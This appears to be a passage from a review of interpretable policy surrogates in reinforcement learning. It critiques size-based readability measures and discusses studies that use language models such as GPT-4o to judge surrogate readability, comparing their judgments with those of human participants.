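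Even one path can be too long. An example path for the rescue mission has 32 conditions, most of which state that a room has no rubble or that an agent isn't in it. This may be why participants predicted better from a written explanation than from the plain list of conditions.

Size and running time also don't account for what a program means. Replacing "feature 7" with "angular velocity" would help a human reader, but it would make the program longer and so less readable by the size measure. A program that always pushes right would score very well on both measures but explain nothing about a policy that balances a pole.

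Kohler and colleagues support their measures by citing agreement with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier than formulas. This agreement covers only kinds of model. Nobody read the roughly 40,000 policies in their experiments, so there is no evidence that a person would find one program easier than another with a slightly worse score. Students in Bastani and colleagues' study even did better with the larger of two surrogates.

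### Language models as readers

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models judge the readability of ORCAID, their method that combines slanted splits with linear formulas. The models rated each surrogate from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, seven about explanations in general and eight about rules and trees for control. The researchers left out all performance figures so that the models would rate only readability.

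On mountain car, ORCAID averaged 4.3 and an ordinary decision tree 2.1. All six judges preferred ORCAID to the tree on seven of the nine tasks. On the other two, the judges were evenly split and the tree had slightly higher average ratings.

Length probably explains some of this. ORCAID's mountain-car models were much smaller than the trees, which had roughly 27 leaves each if they were balanced. A person might well agree that two rules are easier to read than 27. But they might also find a weighted sum of several inputs harder to read than a single threshold, and we can't tell from the ratings which effect would be stronger. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave it to future work to survey people and check whether the judges agree with them.

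The rescue-mission study partly compares language models with people. Explanations from the tree path generally helped both GPT-4 and human participants predict the next move, so the model was a reasonable stand-in for people on that task. When judging quality, GPT-4o usually ranked the tree-path explanations above those from recorded steps, while people had no clear preference. However, GPT-4o compared each explanation with a correct one, whereas people said which was more helpful. That difference is a reason not to treat a model's rating as a prediction of what people will think.

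Ratings from a language model also don't measure whether the surrogate matches the target policy. The ORCAID judges rated the surrogate as a piece of writing, so a clear but wrong rule could have scored just as well. Researchers could instead give a model the surrogate, ask it to predict the network's action in held-out states, and check its predictions against what the network does. Even a high score would not show that people could do the same, because a language model can work through hundreds of conditions without losing track.
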